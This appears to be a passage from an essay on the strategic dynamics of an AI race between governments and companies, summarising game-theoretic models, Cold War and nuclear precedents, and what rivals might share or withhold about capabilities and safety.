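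Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to governments in 2024. He argued that if Washington and Beijing believed in very powerful AI strongly enough to fear it, they would also believe that military and economic dominance was at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes a passage in which he calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", and disagrees with him. Its author, who teaches philosophy, finds that many students who grasp the danger first ask why anyone is still building the technology, though students, unlike governments, are not responsible for defending a country.

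The payoff example shows how a warning could make a state more likely to race. Suppose a state puts the risk of disaster at 0.3 and so prefers joint restraint to racing alone. After a frightening demonstration, it raises its estimate of the risk to 0.35, but also decides that winning is worth 20 instead of 10. Racing alone is now worth 20 × 0.65 − 20 × 0.35, or 6, which is more than the 4 from joint restraint. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races, so the state is back in a prisoner's dilemma.

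Katzke and Futerman would reply that more powerful AI is a greater prize but also makes losing control worse. If the loss in a disaster also doubles, from 20 to 40, racing alone is worth −1 and the state again prefers joint restraint. Much therefore depends on whether officials understand that AI's power raises both the prize and the potential loss.

Even officials who recognize the risk of losing control of AI may decide to go ahead with building it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that they might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies in a large enough market race to build AI that matches humans, even though they can expect success to leave them worse off.

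*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational rivals deploy AI even though society as a whole can expect to lose. It finds that this region grows as the potential catastrophe becomes more damaging. The likely reason is that a disaster hurts a state no matter who causes it, so a state that expects its rival to go ahead gains little safety by holding back. A larger region would make the race more harmful, but this finding does not show that learning of the danger makes anyone race harder. The model also assumes two identical players whose knowledge of safety grows at a fixed rate.

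In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they may race or keep pace with safety research, and if it is high, constant racing is no longer stable. Each company can see the other's progress and respond to it, so restraint by one can lead the other to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

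There is little direct evidence that alarm about AI draws governments into developing it. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI, but it wanted to win a race and was not responding to a warning about losing control. The closest example in AI is probably the suggestion by Huawei's Eric Xu that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could feel the risks that Americans were debating. The US and Chinese governments already treat AI as a contest, so they would learn little about its value from a warning. Warnings might matter more to countries that have not yet joined the race.

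Keeping quiet about the risk could also encourage a race, because officials who hear only about AI's power have a reason to race but don't know the reason to stop. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that policy has to be based on the actual situation and not on messages chosen because they seem safe.

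### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The best-known result about dangerous information in an AI race concerns knowledge of the teams' positions in the race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

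A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, the team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

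| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, a strong one assumes it is probably ahead and takes more care, while a weak one takes more risk. But a weak team can win only if the other is weak too, so secrecy is safer in the first two rows. In the third row, where enmity is lower and skill counts for less, openness is safer.

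Total ignorance is safest in every row, but it requires teams that can't judge even their own abilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. It is much harder to believe that the leading companies in 2026 are that ignorant.

The model gives no reason to hide the danger, because every team in it already knows exactly how its precautions affect the chance of disaster. Only capabilities can be secret. A team that underestimated the danger would presumably take fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

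*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a weaker state can win by luck, and openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads usually decide the race. In the main illustration, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous once a lead of 0.1 gives a state roughly a 65% chance of winning. When luck matters more than that, openness is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and states that are close gain less by cutting corners.

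Emery-Xu and colleagues use Cold War cases to illustrate how knowing a rival's position can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had about 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Knowing the Soviet position earlier might have slowed that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Americans saw that they were close behind and hurried to launch their own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit the categories in their model, so the cases show that both effects are plausible but not which is more common.

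A race can stay dangerous even when one state is far behind. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), if the two sides are moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state will wait until it catches up before using a risky technology. If it is more capable and faces a bitter enemy, it may use the technology before catching up. The United States and China could be in either situation, depending on how much each would hate to lose.

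### When a rival's project seems to endanger everyone

Alarm could also lead to an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can pursue superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the technology's importance, can't find the project, or think they can win the race themselves. Explaining the stakes to a rival removes the first of these protections. The rival might attack with cyberweapons or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding nuclear retaliation, and they suggest that having these options could make an attack more likely.

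*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* points out that a government could promise not to conquer anyone, and mean it, but still endanger other states by accidentally losing control of its AI.

In the payoff example, suppose a state has no project of its own and its rival is racing. An attack would certainly end the rival's project and restore joint restraint, which is worth 4 to the state. The state would accept losses of up to 9 from attacking if there were no risk of disaster, 10.5 if the risk were 0.1 and 13.5 if it were 0.3. With these numbers, most of the temptation to attack comes from fear of defeat, and fear of losing control adds to it.

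Nuclear history offers some evidence for the sabotage argument. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked those facilities. Neither government went ahead. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons more seriously and in secret. In a model by Bas and Coe that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe, an estimate of how soon a rival will finish its weapon predicts a preventive attack better than the existence of the programme does.

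*Superintelligence Strategy* treats the threat of sabotage as stabilizing, but the threat works that way only if both states back down before either one strikes. The best protection is probably for each government to accept that its own project is dangerous too. A government that thinks nobody can control such a system has no reason to expect that destroying its rival's project would make its own any safer.

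### False comfort

Agreement on a danger might also make governments careless. Officials could sign a statement about loss of control, feel they had dealt with the problem, and relax useful rules. Or one government could slow down because it expected its rival to do the same, while the rival kept racing. American officials suspected something like this in the 1980s, when they treated Soviet warnings about nuclear winter as propaganda meant to weaken the West.

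Only the first of these mistakes clearly makes a disaster more likely, while the second mainly changes who wins. Suppose the risk is 0.3 and there is a 50% chance that the rival will hold back, but a warm joint statement persuades a state that the chance is 70%. The state holds back, and its expected payoff is −2.75, compared with about −1.6 if it had raced. If the rival races, the world is no worse off, because the example assumes that one racer is as dangerous as two. If the rival also holds back, the world is safer. But a government that discovered it had been fooled would be much harder to persuade again.

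The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most troubling precedent. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning them in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme in closed cities. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The treaty reassured the American government while giving the Soviet government cover for its programme. But it did not lead the United States to disarm, since Nixon had already decided to do that for his own reasons.

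There is no clear sign yet that statements about AI have made either government complacent. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips two months after the September agreement, and Bessent's plan for the talks included no commitment to slow down. The side that slows down first may also lose less than people fear. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival never slows. The leader loses only about 1.5% of the value it would have had by racing. If the danger is high enough, the leader can gain by slowing down for a while. But these figures are invented, like those in the payoff example, and a government that feared conquest would weigh the loss of a lead very differently.

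*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, found that monitoring can backfire. Suppose a race between two companies would end in disaster after a year on average, and each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop at all. With the paper's figures, the two can still stop together if news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive. If it takes between about seven and 28 months, each prefers to wait and see whether the other has stopped, so both keep racing. Stopping first becomes worthwhile if news arrives sooner than that. An inspection scheme that reports too slowly could therefore be worse than none, though only within a certain range of trust.

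### What to share and what to keep back

The four arguments lead to different advice about what governments should tell each other:

| If this is the main problem | Share | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm attracts states | Evidence that controls fail, including on one's own systems | Displays of what AI could win for its owner |
| Close rivals cut corners | Safety methods and evidence of the danger | Capabilities, if small leads decide the race |
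| Fear leads to attacks | Evidence that every such project is dangerous, and proof of precautions | Exact locations and expected completion dates |
| Agreement lulls governments | Prompt proof of whether each side has slowed down | Nothing that would reveal a breach |

Evidence of the danger is always worth sharing, as long as it doesn't include instructions for building a stronger model. It is less clear whether a government should reveal how advanced its own AI is. Hiding its capabilities may avoid provoking a close rival, but Fudenberg and Koh also found that hidden progress can make restraint harder to sustain. The longer a company can keep a new model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. If the danger is moderate, an agreement to hold back fails when models can be kept secret for long enough.

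*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that could help, in which the leading state shares some of its other discoveries and the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology. When the rewards of coming first are high, this works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small. Governments could also limit what inspectors report. Inspectors could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without saying how far below or what the model could do. A rival would then learn that the other side had kept its promise, but not how close the race was.
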